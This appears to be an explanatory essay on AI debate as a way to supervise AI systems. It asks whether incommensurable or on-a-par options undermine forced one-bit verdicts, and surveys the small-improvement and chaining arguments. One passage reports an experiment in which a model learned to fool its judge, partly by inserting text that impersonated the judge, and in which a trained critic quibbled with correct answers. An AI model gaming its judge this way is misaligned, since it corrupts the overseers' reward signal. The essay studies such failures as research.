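# Incommensurable Values and Parity as Limits on AI Debate Verdicts

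## What does an AI debate ask of its judge?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, and the judge's verdict decides which of them wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that the honest side would win. That hope is clearest when a question has one correct answer. But many questions people want to ask a capable AI system are about which of two options is better, and philosophers dispute whether every such question has an answer.

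### Supervising work that people cannot check

Developers can teach an AI system some tasks by demonstration, for instance by labelling images for it to imitate. For other tasks, people can recognise success even if they cannot perform the task themselves. Few people can steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed one. Irving and colleagues were concerned with a third kind of task, where a person cannot tell whether a finished answer is right because it is too complicated or its flaw is too subtle. A second system could point out flaws, but the person may be unable to judge those objections, which may also be flawed. In a debate, the two systems therefore keep objecting to each other until the dispute is narrow enough for the person to settle.

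*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example, a hypothetical AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes dozens of choices, many with several plausible alternatives. It should also follow rules that the task doesn't state, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to check all of this directly.

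### The debate game

In its simplest form the game runs as follows.

1. Both AI systems, by custom Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: whatever one side gains, the other loses, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

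The judge needs an instruction in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues suggest that the winner should be the agent that said the most useful true thing. Developers would train the systems by self-play, having a model argue against a copy of itself many thousands of times and rewarding the winner. After training, users need only the opening answer, so no debate has to take place.

"AI Safety via Debate" bases its case on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". It calls this an empirical matter, so the claim could hold for some judges and questions and fail for others. If it does hold, the hope is that both systems will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. "Honest argument wins" therefore means that honesty is the better strategy once both sides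 play well. An honest debater may still lose a particular debate through a clumsy argument or an inattentive judge.

Later theorists have made the idea exact. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice can always win by playing honestly if the claim under debate is correct, and Bob can win with overwhelming probability by playing honestly if it is incorrect, whatever the other does. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice against every opponent. This result took some years to reach because of the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can easily produce an argument so tangled that an equally capable opponent cannot find the mistake in it. Li and colleagues avoid the problem only for questions that break down into sub-questions in a stable way, so that no small error in one part overturns the whole. Their guarantee also assumes that the claim is either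 correct or incorrect.

### Alaska or Bali

The founding paper explains the game with an example in which someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has nothing to add that could change the judge's mind.

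The debaters leave out nearly everything they could say about the choice, including Bali's beaches, Alaska's mild summers and the merits of Hawaii. They follow one line of argument through a very large tree of possible ones. A strong debater picks the line on which it expects to do best, so losing on that line is evidence that it would have lost on the others too. A short debate can therefore, in principle, stand in for an examination of the whole tree.

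Irving and colleagues write that perfect play in the vacation example finds the best destination in two rounds, provided the judge "is able to rank pairs of vacation destinations". They repeat this condition when they compare debate with a related training method. Irving and Askell likewise write in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that the debate could stop after the two opening answers if the judge could reliably decide between them.

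A little notation shows how much work the condition does. Let H(x, y) = 1 if the judge finds destination x at least as good as destination y, and 0 otherwise. Alice names x, Bob names y, and Alice wins if H(x, y) = 1. She has a sure win exactly when

∃x ∀y H(x, y) = 1,

in words, when some destination is at least as good as every other. If the judge can rank every pair on a finite list, and does so without going round in circles, there is always such a destination, and naming it is Alice's only safe opening. (If several tie for the top, any of them will do.)

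Now suppose the list holds only Alaska and Bali, and neither is at least as good as the other. Whichever Alice names, Bob wins by naming the other. If Bob instead has to name a *better* destination, which is closer to how the founding paper describes the game, Alice wins with either. Under both rules, the verdict depends on who spoke first and who had to prove what, and a win for Alaska is no evidence that Alaska is at least as good as Bali.

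### A judge who returns one bit

The same assumption appears in the mathematics. To study the power of debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H: Q → {0, 1}, which takes a statement and returns a single bit for true or false. Alone, H can settle only questions that are easy to compute. If one AI system may offer H evidence x to check, H can also settle questions whose answers are easy to verify once found. If a second system may reply with y, the formula becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), and each further round adds another quantifier. When the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal debate before this weak judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this result as an analogy and do not expect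 real systems to match it.

One of their illustrations is counting the prime numbers below some huge limit. Alice states the total and the number of primes in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on, until the dispute concerns a single number. The judge tests whether that number is prime. The procedure works because the final question has a factual answer. In the holiday debate, once the passport and the airfare are settled, the judge still has to make their own comparison of the two trips.

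Theorists have kept the one-bit judge. Li and colleagues represent human judgment as an oracle that answers 0 or 1 to any question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), ask how many bits of a transcript a judge must read to decide a yes-or-no function correctly. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues state the requirement most explicitly, in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026). They count a judge as valid only if every question has a unique label, 0 or 1, that the first debater can successfully defend against all replies. They note that some other researchers let the judge return a score for how strongly the transcript supports an answer. Scores are finer than bits, but one score must still be higher than, lower than or equal to another.

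### Better, worse, equally good

Those three possibilities seem to cover every comparison of lengths or weights. Philosophers have long asked whether they also cover every comparison of values, and discussing that question requires some vocabulary.

Every comparison of value is made in some respect, which the philosopher Ruth Chang calls the "covering consideration". Chang (2002) points out in *The Possibility of Parity* that Mozart cannot simply be better than Michelangelo, though he can be more creative, or better at chess or spelling. The respect may include many things. "Goodness as a career" might be just a list that includes salary, interest, colleagues and time for one's family. The debate about Alaska and Bali concerns goodness as a holiday for this traveller, which includes warmth, scenery, cost and the length of the flight. Bali may well be better for warmth and Alaska for scenery,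 but the judge has to say which is better as a holiday.

Chang uses the term "Trichotomy Thesis" for an assumption she finds nearly everywhere, that if two things are comparable in some respect, then one is better than the other, or worse, or they are equally good. According to Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013), two things are comparable if some positive relation holds between them, meaning one that specifies how they stand. "Better than" is a positive relation, but "not better than" is negative because it leaves open whether the first thing is worse, equal, or something else.

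Terminology varies for cases where none of the three relations holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Incommensurable Values* calls two options *incommensurable* when neither is better and they are not equally good, and *incomparable* when no positive relation holds between them. The two words apply to the same cases for anyone who accepts trichotomy, but someone who believes in a further positive relation can call two options incommensurable without calling them incomparable.

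A one-bit judge given one statement at a time could mark "Alaska is better", "Bali is better" and "they are equally good" all false without contradiction. It cannot do this when the rules allow only a single bit for the pair, Alaska or Bali. The judge must then give a forced verdict, a ruling for one side with no option to declare a tie or anything else. If the two trips are equally good, a forced verdict does little harm, since the traveller loses nothing by following it. But if they are incommensurable, the verdict presents them as ranked when they are not.

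### Why a judge may fail to rank two options

A judge who cannot say whether Alaska or Bali is the better holiday may be in one of three quite different situations.

The simplest is that the judge lacks facts, or the time and clarity to weigh them. The passport is such a fact. Irving and Askell list bias, missing expertise and limited mental capacity among the reasons people answer questions about their values badly, but add that "we still believe the right answer exists as a meaningful concept". They mean the answer a person would give with all relevant knowledge, unlimited time and every bias pointed out, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Debate was designed for a judge who lacks facts or can't weigh them well, because each side has a motive to supply any fact the other leaves out.

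Or there may be several people with different values, as when one member of a couple loves heat and the other loves glaciers. Irving and Askell expect disagreement between individuals and cultures to survive even in reflective equilibrium, and they confine most of their discussion to a single person's values because that problem is hard enough. Here each person may have a perfectly good ranking, but they lack a rule for combining the rankings, or a decision about whose should count. Those are matters for politics and the theory of voting.

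The remaining possibility is that there is no ranking to find. A traveller might know everything about both trips, think about them for as long as anyone could wish, and still judge that neither Bali nor Alaska is the better holiday for her and that they are not equally good. Another fact about passports would not help her, nor would a vote. Irving and colleagues come close to this case when they remark that the two places may be too dissimilar to compare, but they class this as an admission of ignorance.

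Philosophers dispute whether anyone is ever in her position. Some hold that one trip must be better, or the two equal, and that she merely cannot tell which. Others say that the trips are incomparable, or that it is neither true nor false that one is better. Chang herself argues that they may be comparable by a fourth relation. On any of these views except the first, a debate that must end in favour of Alaska or Bali has no correct ranking to reach, however honest the debaters and however able the judge.

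### What debate experiments have tested so far

By late 2026 debate had moved from thought experiments to training large models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google DeepMind model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When the model argued alone, it soon learned to fool the judge, in part by inserting text that impersonated the judge. When a critic argued against it, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at about 75 per cent, compared with 73 without the critic. But even when the researchers instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, training it to win taught it to quibble with them.

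Other results are mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped weaker judges in three of five model pairings on programming and logic tasks. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while hearing from a single AI adviser did not help. AI judges did not consistently improve with debate.

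In all three studies the experimenters held an answer key, so they could measure how well debate makes up for a judge's missing knowledge or skill. Using a key made sense because, as Carro and colleagues explain, nobody can score the judge without a known answer, and a change of mind after a debate need not be an improvement. They name one exception among existing debate experiments, their own earlier study on subjective questions, which measured the debaters' persuasiveness instead of the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues warn that tasks involving value judgments may behave differently from mathematics, and they call the transfer to domains without a checkable truth the most critical open question.

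## How does the small-improvement argument work?

There may be no correct answer to whether Alaska or Bali is the better holiday, and the best-known reason for thinking so is the small-improvement argument. Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays on the subject surveys seven kinds of argument that some options are incomparable, and rates this one the most powerful. The argument begins with three judgments that a traveller might make about her holidays. If all three are true, Alaska and Bali are not equally good, even though neither is better.

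### The argument in steps

Suppose the traveller knows both trips well. A travel agent now offers her Alaska+, the same Alaska trip at a slightly lower price. The comparison is still about how good each trip would be as a holiday for her, cost included.

1. Neither Alaska nor Bali is better than the other.
2. Alaska+ is better than Alaska.
3. Alaska+ is not better than Bali.
4. Therefore Alaska and Bali are not equally good (from 2 and 3).
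5. Therefore Alaska is not better than Bali, not worse than Bali, and not equally good (from 1 and 4).

Only step 4 needs a proof. Write x ≻ y for "x is better than y" and x ∼ y for "x and y are equally good". Suppose for contradiction that Alaska ∼ Bali. By premise 2, Alaska+ ≻ Alaska. Anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other, so Alaska+ ≻ Bali. This contradicts premise 3, so Alaska and Bali are not equally good.

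The proof uses the following principle:

(x ≻ y and y ∼ z) → x ≻ z.

Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, calls the argument's transitivity principle "P.I. transitivity", for "preferred-indifferent", because many writers state the argument in terms of a person's preferences. Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) relies instead on the "Substitutability of Equality", the rule that one of two equally good things can always replace the other in a comparison. P.I. transitivity follows from that rule. Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, offer a version that they believe needs no transitivity, because it only swaps x for y after assuming x = y. Raleigh answers that logic permits this swap only when x and y are the same thing. Alaska and Bali would still be different holidays even if they were equally good, so the swap depends on an assumption about value.

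The assumption is natural. A traveller who finds two Bali hotels equally good will choose the one that adds a free breakfast. But the traveller in the argument, who was torn between Alaska and Bali, is still torn when Alaska gets a little cheaper.

### From preferences to careers and poets

The idea began in the study of preference. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage used a small bonus to test whether someone is indifferent between two things or prefers one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a version of the argument in a 1958 work by R. Duncan Luce, who credited it to Howard Raiffa. The earliest version Chang knows of is Ronald de Sousa's, from 1974. De Sousa imagined a woman who seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so if she were indifferent, she should also prefer $1,500 to her virtue, but she does not. He concluded that the alternatives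 were incomparable.

In the 1980s Derek Parfit, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joseph Raz applied the argument to value. Raz described a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong. Parfit's example is a literary prize for which two poets and a novelist are competing. The Novelist is neither better nor worse than the First Poet, and the Second Poet is slightly better than the First. Parfit thought it need not follow that the Second Poet is better than the Novelist. A prize jury faces the same puzzle as Raz's chooser even though it is judging other people's merit, so the chooser's wishes about her own life need not be the source of the puzzle.

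Chang gave the argument its present name and insisted that all its premises compare the options in the same respect. She notes that earlier versions often "sweetened" an option with something that may have been irrelevant to the comparison, such as a dollar. A hundred dollars would make the First Poet richer without making him a better poet. The argument would then fail, because Premise 2 would be true only of his finances and not of his literary merit.

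### "Not better" or "I cannot tell"?

The argument requires the traveller to claim that Bali is not better, which is stronger than saying she cannot tell whether it is. If she cannot tell, Bali may in fact be better.

The philosopher Donald Regan thinks that one of the three standard relations always holds, and he denies that the traveller is entitled to the stronger claim. According to Chang, he objects that the three judgments seem reasonable together only when the options are very different, and that very different options are hard to compare correctly. He concludes that the traveller should say only that she is uncertain.

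Chang replies with the example of a hiring committee that must appoint the more talented of two philosophers, Eunice, a metaphysician, and Janice, who works on ethics. The members study all the written work, argue about it at length, gather opinions from across the country, and conclude that neither candidate is more talented. Chang takes this as positive evidence that neither is, since the committee looked carefully for a difference. Regan can insist that the members are mistaken, but he must then attribute the same mistake to a great many careful people. Still, a thorough search would also find no difference if the candidates differed by less than anyone could detect.

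*Hard Choices* therefore turns to a case with less room for ignorance. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and asks only which tastes better to her right now. Her own judgment settles that question, within a margin of error. She finds that neither tastes better. A dollop of whipped cream improves the pie, but she still finds that neither dessert tastes better than the other. Chang makes the same point about pain. A patient choosing between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year has similar authority to judge which hurts more.

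Choosing a holiday is less like this, because the traveller has to predict how much she will enjoy each trip. For such cases Chang appeals to practical certainty, which is enough confidence to act, given the stakes. A person who is fairly sure she switched off the kitchen lights need not go home to check, but she would need to be much surer that she had not left a baby in the car. The traveller may likewise be certain enough that neither trip is better. This justifies her in acting on premise 1, but the premise could still be false.

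Premise 1 could also fail because "better" is vague. It may be neither true nor false that Bali is better, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. Espinoza contends in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument cannot distinguish this kind of indeterminacy from incomparability.

### How small an improvement?

If the improvement is too large, Alaska+ will be better than Bali and premise 3 will be false, but if it is too small, the traveller may not notice it. In the dessert case, Chang advises the taster to add a second dollop of cream and some cinnamon if one dollop falls within her margin of error.

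The improvement has to exceed the margin by a good deal. Suppose, contrary to the argument's conclusion, that each holiday has an exact dollar value for the traveller, and that she cannot detect differences of $100 or less. Bali is worth $80 more than Alaska, so she judges that neither is better. Alaska+ costs $150 less than Alaska, so she correctly judges it better than Alaska. But it is only $70 better than Bali, so she again judges that neither is better. She has made all three of the argument's judgments, but the two that neither holiday is better are false.

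This cannot happen if the discount is more than $200. In general, let m be the largest difference she fails to detect and d the size of the improvement. If Alaska and Bali differ by at most m, then Alaska+ is better than Bali by at least d − m. When d > 2m, that difference is greater than m, so she would notice that Alaska+ is better.

But nobody knows the value of m for Alaska and Bali. It is presumably larger than for two versions of the same trip, and someone who agrees with Regan can say it is large enough to hide any improvement that leaves the traveller undecided. That reply is less believable for the sorbet and the pie, because one dessert would have to taste considerably better to someone who cannot detect the difference while eating them.

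### What people say when asked

Messerli and Reuter tested whether people without philosophical training make the three judgments. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first study, 99 people compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist, and 97 others compared careers at two similar New York law firms. Participants could answer "better", "worse" or "neither better nor worse". The researchers then added two days' holiday to one option and asked again. Finally, they asked participants to compare two legal careers, one with the extra holiday and one without it.

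Of the 42 people who first answered "neither" about law and art, 33 gave the same answer after the improvement. Of the 92 who first answered "neither" about the two law firms, only 9 did so again, while 78 chose the firm with more holiday. In a second study, people compared going out with friends and doing sport, with one dollar as the improvement, and 60 per cent of those who had answered "neither" did so again. When the choice was between two fitness clubs, 77 per cent switched to the club that came with the dollar. People evidently respond differently when the options are unlike each other, as defenders of the argument expect.

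Fewer people than expected accepted premise 2. Of the 33 who stayed with "neither" about law and art, only 20 said that the legal career with extra holiday was better than the one without, which is not significantly more than half. The share was 71 per cent in the friends-and-sport study. Only 20 of the original 99 people therefore made all three judgments about law and art. This does not refute the argument, which needs the three judgments to be true of only one pair of options.

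The answer "neither better nor worse" is a more serious problem, because participants had no way to say "equally good" or "I cannot tell". Some who chose "neither" may just have been unsure. Messerli and Reuter reply that people know what friends and sport are like, and that anyone unsure of a slight preference should have been able to decide once the improvement was added. But a dollar is a tiny improvement, and the calculation above shows that even a noticeable one can leave an unsure person still unsure.

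A third study measured how large the improvement had to be. Messerli and Reuter asked 71 people who had answered "neither" about law and architecture how many extra days of holiday would make them prefer one of the careers. The average was about nine. If they had thought the careers exactly equal, a single day should have been enough. Incommensurability would explain the gap, but so would people comparing careers very imprecisely.

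Messerli and Reuter say that anyone who makes all three judgments violates transitivity. They rely on the principle that two options are equal whenever neither is better, which the argument's defenders deny. Someone who makes these judgments would violate P.I. transitivity only if they also judged the two careers equally good.

### Do the reasons for the premises conflict?

The weak support for premise 2 led to further experiments, reported in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice* (Reuter and Messerli 2017). Each of 151 participants named a pair of drinks, events or courses of study in which they could not tell which option was better. The researchers offered a 5 per cent discount on one of the two. They then asked those who still answered "neither" whether the discounted option was better than the same option at full price. A separate group of 103 people answered only this last question.

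| Choice | Still "neither" after the discount | Of these, call the discounted option better than the same option at full price | Say so when asked only this question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 21 | 6 (29%) | 85% |
| Events | 14 | 3 (21%) | 91% |
| Courses of study | 29 | 17 (59%) | 89% |

People who have just said that a discount on coffee doesn't make it better than tea seem reluctant to say that it makes the coffee better than the same coffee at full price. Reuter and Messerli suggest that they are less reluctant when the choice is important. To test this, they asked 161 people about living in one of two countries, with an extra dollar a week as the improvement. Among those who stayed with "neither", 13 of 39 accepted premise 2 for a one-year stay and 22 of 42 for a 25-year stay, a difference just short of statistical significance.

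Participants also judged whether tossing a coin would be an appropriate way to choose. Some philosophers, including Chang, think a coin toss is appropriate between equally good options but not in a hard choice. Yet about half the participants with a hard choice between drinks or courses accepted a coin toss, as did 11 of 14 with a hard choice between events. These shares did not differ significantly from those among people who had let the discount decide, so in this respect, at least, people did not treat hard choices differently from ties.

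The reluctance over premise 2 resembles an objection that Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza published in 2010, which Gustafsson's thesis, *Essays on value, preference and freedom*, summarises. According to the objection, there may be a reason to believe each premise, but the reasons conflict, so there is no reason to believe all the premises together. For example, one witness may give the police a reason to believe that a suspect was in Paris at noon, and another a reason to believe that he was in Rome, but the police then have no reason to believe that he was in both. A traveller's reasons might conflict in the same way if she accepts premise 3 because such a small saving does not matter, and premise 2 because even a small saving does.

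Carlson replied in *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) that changing one of the premises removes the conflict. In the holiday case, the traveller can also avoid the conflict by giving a better reason for premise 3. The saving matters in both comparisons, but it decides between Alaska and Alaska+ because it is their only difference, while it need not decide between Alaska+ and Bali, where it is one consideration among many. The objection is therefore a problem only for someone who accepts premise 3 because they think the saving is trivial.

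### Giving up transitivity instead

A person who accepts all three premises can still avoid the conclusion by rejecting P.I. transitivity. Raleigh shows this by running the argument in reverse, adding to the premises completeness, the claim that one of the three standard relations holds between any two options. Since neither Alaska nor Bali is better, they must be equally good. Alaska+ is then better than Alaska, and Alaska and Bali are equally good, yet Alaska+ is not better than Bali, so P.I. transitivity is false. The premises are consistent with either completeness or transitivity, but not both, and Raleigh complains that defenders of the argument usually assume transitivity without defending it. *Small amendment arguments* treats the small-improvement argument as one of three related arguments and works out exactly which conditions of rationality each requires.

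The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves a person with what she had at the start and less money. Suppose the traveller thinks Bali is exactly as good as both Alaska and Alaska+. She holds a ticket to Alaska and pays $10 to exchange it for Alaska+. She is willing to exchange that for Bali, and Bali for Alaska, so she ends where she began, $10 poorer. Raleigh reports the reply that a traveller who foresees this can refuse to trade. The example also gives little reason to favour transitivity over completeness, because a traveller who thinks the trips incommensurable could make the same exchanges.

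Critics of transitivity offer counterexamples, including long series of tiny changes and cases where different features matter in different comparisons. Raleigh leans weakly towards keeping transitivity. Another reason to keep it is that a traveller who learns that two trips are equally good expects a discount on one to settle her choice. If the discount might not settle it, she has learned little more than that neither trip is better.

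If the three judgments are true and P.I. transitivity holds, then Alaska is neither better than Bali, nor worse, nor equally good. One such pair refutes completeness, though it doesn't show how common such pairs are. De Sousa and Raz concluded that the options in their examples were incomparable. That follows only if better, worse and equally good are the only positive relations, which Chang denies.

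## Are such options on a par, roughly equal or incomparable?

If the small-improvement argument works, it shows only that neither Alaska nor Bali is better and that they are not equally good. Philosophers who accept this disagree about whether the two trips compare in some other way. Joseph Raz would say that they do not and are therefore incomparable. James Griffin and Derek Parfit would call them roughly equal, and Chang would say that they are on a par.

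If "incomparable" simply means "neither better, nor worse, nor equally good", Raz is right by definition. Chang, in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2016), replies with a story about two communities on opposite banks of a river. The people on one bank recognise only "better" and "worse", and call every other pair incomparable. Someone from the other bank says that two fish are equally good. Most readers will think that the first community has overlooked a way of comparing fish, since a fish and its exact duplicate are surely comparable. People who recognise three relations may have overlooked a fourth in the same way. The story shows that the question is about more than definitions, though it doesn't show that there is a fourth relation.

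### Raz on incomparable options

Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), trace the current debate to a test Raz proposed in 1986. Under this test, two valuable options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and there is, or could be, another option that is better than one of them but not better than the other. Alaska+ is such an option. Raz uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, so for him any pair that passes the test is incomparable.

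Raz's view that such options are incomparable is less drastic than it sounds. Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, quotes him as allowing that a large amount of one good may be better than a certain amount of another, even if a smaller amount is incomparable with it. Raz could therefore agree that a wonderful fortnight in Bali is better than a miserable one in Alaska. He also doesn't think that a traveller facing incomparable trips should be indifferent, as she could be if they were equally good. She can use reason to establish that both trips are worth choosing, or "eligible", but she has to choose between them by an act of will.

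Raz also thinks that some relationships depend on a belief in incomparability. In his example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month and reacts with indignation. Raz's explanation is that a person who thinks companionship and money comparable is not capable of that kind of companionship. He rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. Chang objects that, on Raz's view, incomparability would depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. The choice between the two holidays doesn't involve such a relationship, so the case for calling them incomparable rests on Raz's test alone.

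### Griffin and Parfit on rough equality

Parfit asked whether, if Proust and Keats were not exactly equally great, one of them must have been the greater writer. He thought such precision was impossible even in principle. But some poets are clearly greater than some novelists, and to varying degrees, so he concluded that poets and novelists are comparable, but only roughly, or as he later put it, imprecisely.

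Parfit's later examples include pain. If two ordeals are equally intense and one lasts twice as long, it may be twice as bad. But if they differ greatly in both intensity and length, there is no scale for weighing one against the other. He thought people expect precision because they imagine goodness as a position on a line, which is always precise.

"Roughly equal" in Parfit's sense does not mean, as it might in everyday use, that the difference in value is small or that the choice is unimportant. Two careers may be roughly equal even though a great deal depends on which one a person picks.

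Parfit also denied that imprecision is a kind of vagueness or ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as calling it "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts". According to the entry, he rejected vagueness both in the world itself and in our concepts. A traveller who knew everything about Alaska and Bali would therefore know that they were imprecisely equal. It is less clear that Griffin would agree. Chang used to group his view with her own, but now suspects that he had some kind of indeterminacy in mind.

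Chang objects that "imprecise equality" is a misleading name for Parfit's relation because it is not a way of being equal, even though being imprecisely better is a way of being better. If Alaska is exactly as good as Bali, and Bali is exactly as good as a third trip, then Alaska is exactly as good as the third trip. Imprecise equality doesn't carry over like this, since Alaska may be imprecisely equal to Bali, and Bali to Alaska+, although Alaska is worse than Alaska+. Chang concludes that Parfit had found a fourth relation, and that "parity" would be a better name for it.

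Parfit wrote that two things are imprecisely equal if neither is better and some third thing could be better or worse than one of them but not the other. This is almost exactly Raz's test for incomparability. Chang points out that Parfit must add that the two things are comparable, or his definition will include incomparable things too. Since Raz and Parfit describe the same pattern of judgments, we cannot tell from the pattern alone which of them is right. Someone who sides with Parfit needs a separate reason to think that Alaska and Bali are comparable.

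### Chang's chaining argument

Chang offers such a reason, using Mozart and Michelangelo. Assume that neither was more creative than the other and that they were not equally creative. Now imagine a sculptor just like Michelangelo but slightly worse in one respect relevant to creativity, then another who is slightly worse than that, and so on down to Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, sets out the argument in numbered steps, which in simplified form are these:

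1. Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and they are not equally creative.
2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because Mozart is clearly more creative.
3. A series of possible sculptors leads from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, and each differs from the next by a small change in a single respect.
4. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the series, he is comparable with the next.
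5. Therefore Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. Therefore some positive relation other than "more creative", "less creative" and "equally creative" holds between them (from 1 and 5).

Step 2 shows that the difference between music and sculpture is not enough to make the two artists incomparable. If it were, Mozart would be incomparable with Talentlessi too.

The controversial premise is step 4, which Chang calls the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle. She finds it hard to believe that a tiny change in one respect could make two comparable people incomparable. There would be an evaluative difference between them before the change and none afterwards, not even a difference of zero. The principle is weaker than the claim that comparability is transitive. That claim would be enough to establish the conclusion, since Mozart and Michelangelo are both comparable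 with Talentlessi, but Chang considers it too controversial to rely on.

Chang describes parity in terms of the size and direction of the evaluative difference between two things. If one is better, the difference has a nonzero size and favours that one. If they are equally good, its size is zero. If they are incomparable, there is no evaluative difference at all. If they are on a par, the difference has a nonzero size but favours neither. For example, Mozart and Michelangelo were creative in very different ways, but both were geniuses, so they are in what Chang calls the same "neighbourhood" of creativity.

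Chang has compared this kind of difference to the distance between London and Glasgow, which is 345 air miles in either direction. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, replies that distance belongs to a pair of cities, whereas goodness belongs to each thing by itself. How far north each city is would be a closer analogy, but that difference has a direction, since Glasgow is further north. Chang may mean a difference in the kind of value rather than its amount, but Carlson thinks this sounds more like incomparability. Given these criticisms, the case for parity depends mostly on the chaining argument.

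### Does comparability survive the whole series?

Chang accepts that step 4 has exceptions, such as when small changes add up to a new value. If a lawyer's salary rose in small steps from $82,000 to $515,600, at some point she would join the very rich, which may matter to the comparison in its own right.

Another exception arises when nobody can balance the relevant considerations against each other. Suppose, as many economists have, that one person's well-being cannot be weighed against another's. One outcome is then better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Let outcome A give two people well-being of (10, 9), and outcome B give them (9, 10). A and B are incomparable. But raising the first person's well-being in B from 9 to 10 makes B (10, 10), which is better than A. A small change in one respect has made the two outcomes comparable. Chang therefore limits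 step 4 to cases where the considerations can be balanced.

Boot argues that the same trouble arises in every hard case. He scores careers on salary and working environment. Career A scores (10, 5), B scores (5, 10), and C, the counterpart of Talentlessi, scores (1, 5). C is worse than B in both respects. If C's salary rises one point at a time, C eventually becomes A. Up to 5 points there is nothing to weigh, because C is not better than B in any respect. Beyond 5 points C has the better salary and B the better working environment, so comparing them requires weighing one against the other. Raz and Chang disagree about whether anyone can do that.

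A defender of Chang could start instead with a career that is slightly better paid than B but much less pleasant, such as (6, 5). If B is still the better career, someone has already weighed salary against pleasantness. Boot answers that if the advantage in salary is negligible, people can ignore it without weighing anything, and if it isn't, a defender of incomparability may deny that B is better. Even if B is better, he says, there is still an important change along the series, because people are rationally required to choose B at the bottom but may choose either career at the top. Several philosophers, including Raz, think that when two options are not equally good and it is rational to choose either, this is a sign that they are incomparable.

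It is hard to deny that a much pleasanter workplace can outweigh a modest difference in pay, so some weighing seems possible. But we may be able to weigh lopsided cases without being able to weigh evenly matched ones, and Raz's remark about larger and smaller amounts of a good allows for this. Boot's objections show that Raz can consistently resist the chaining argument, but not that parity is impossible. Boot says he aims only to challenge Chang's argument.

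Elson has a different objection, that step 4 may be attractive only because "comparable" is vague. One could argue in the same way that a person with £1 is not rich, that one more pound never makes anyone rich, and that a person with a million pounds is therefore not rich. This is called a sorites argument, and it fails because "rich" has no exact boundary. Chang was aware of the resemblance and replied that some arguments of this form are sound. For example, 0 is a natural number, and adding 1 to a natural number always gives another, so 1, 2, 3 and so on are all natural numbers. She also remarked that "comparable" does not seem to come in degrees, and argued at length that hard comparisons are not borderline cases of "better".

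Elson replies that the danger remains even if that last argument succeeds. Someone may hold that Mozart and Michelangelo are definitely incomparable, but that it is vague where in the series incomparability begins. Step 4 would then seem as convincing as the premise about one more pound, and would be just as unreliable. Someone who instead believes that incomparability begins at an exact point has no reason to accept step 4, which rules out such a point, and the rest of the argument doesn't give them one.

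Chang has a partial answer. If Michelangelo is definitely not more creative than Mozart, less creative or equally creative, he could be a borderline case of "comparable with Mozart" only by being a borderline case of some fourth relation. That seems right about Michelangelo, but Elson's opponent of parity places the borderline cases among less creative sculptors, where it is unclear whether Mozart is more creative than they are.

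Elson does not claim to have proved that the chaining argument is a fallacy. The argument about pounds must have gone wrong somewhere because everyone knows that a millionaire is rich, but nobody can be as confident that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. Andersson's *Parity and Comparability* (2016) raises a further concern about Chang's argument that the options are not incomparable. The chaining argument may reassure someone who already finds parity plausible, but Raz could accept all its uncontroversial premises and keep his view.

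### Two ways to define parity

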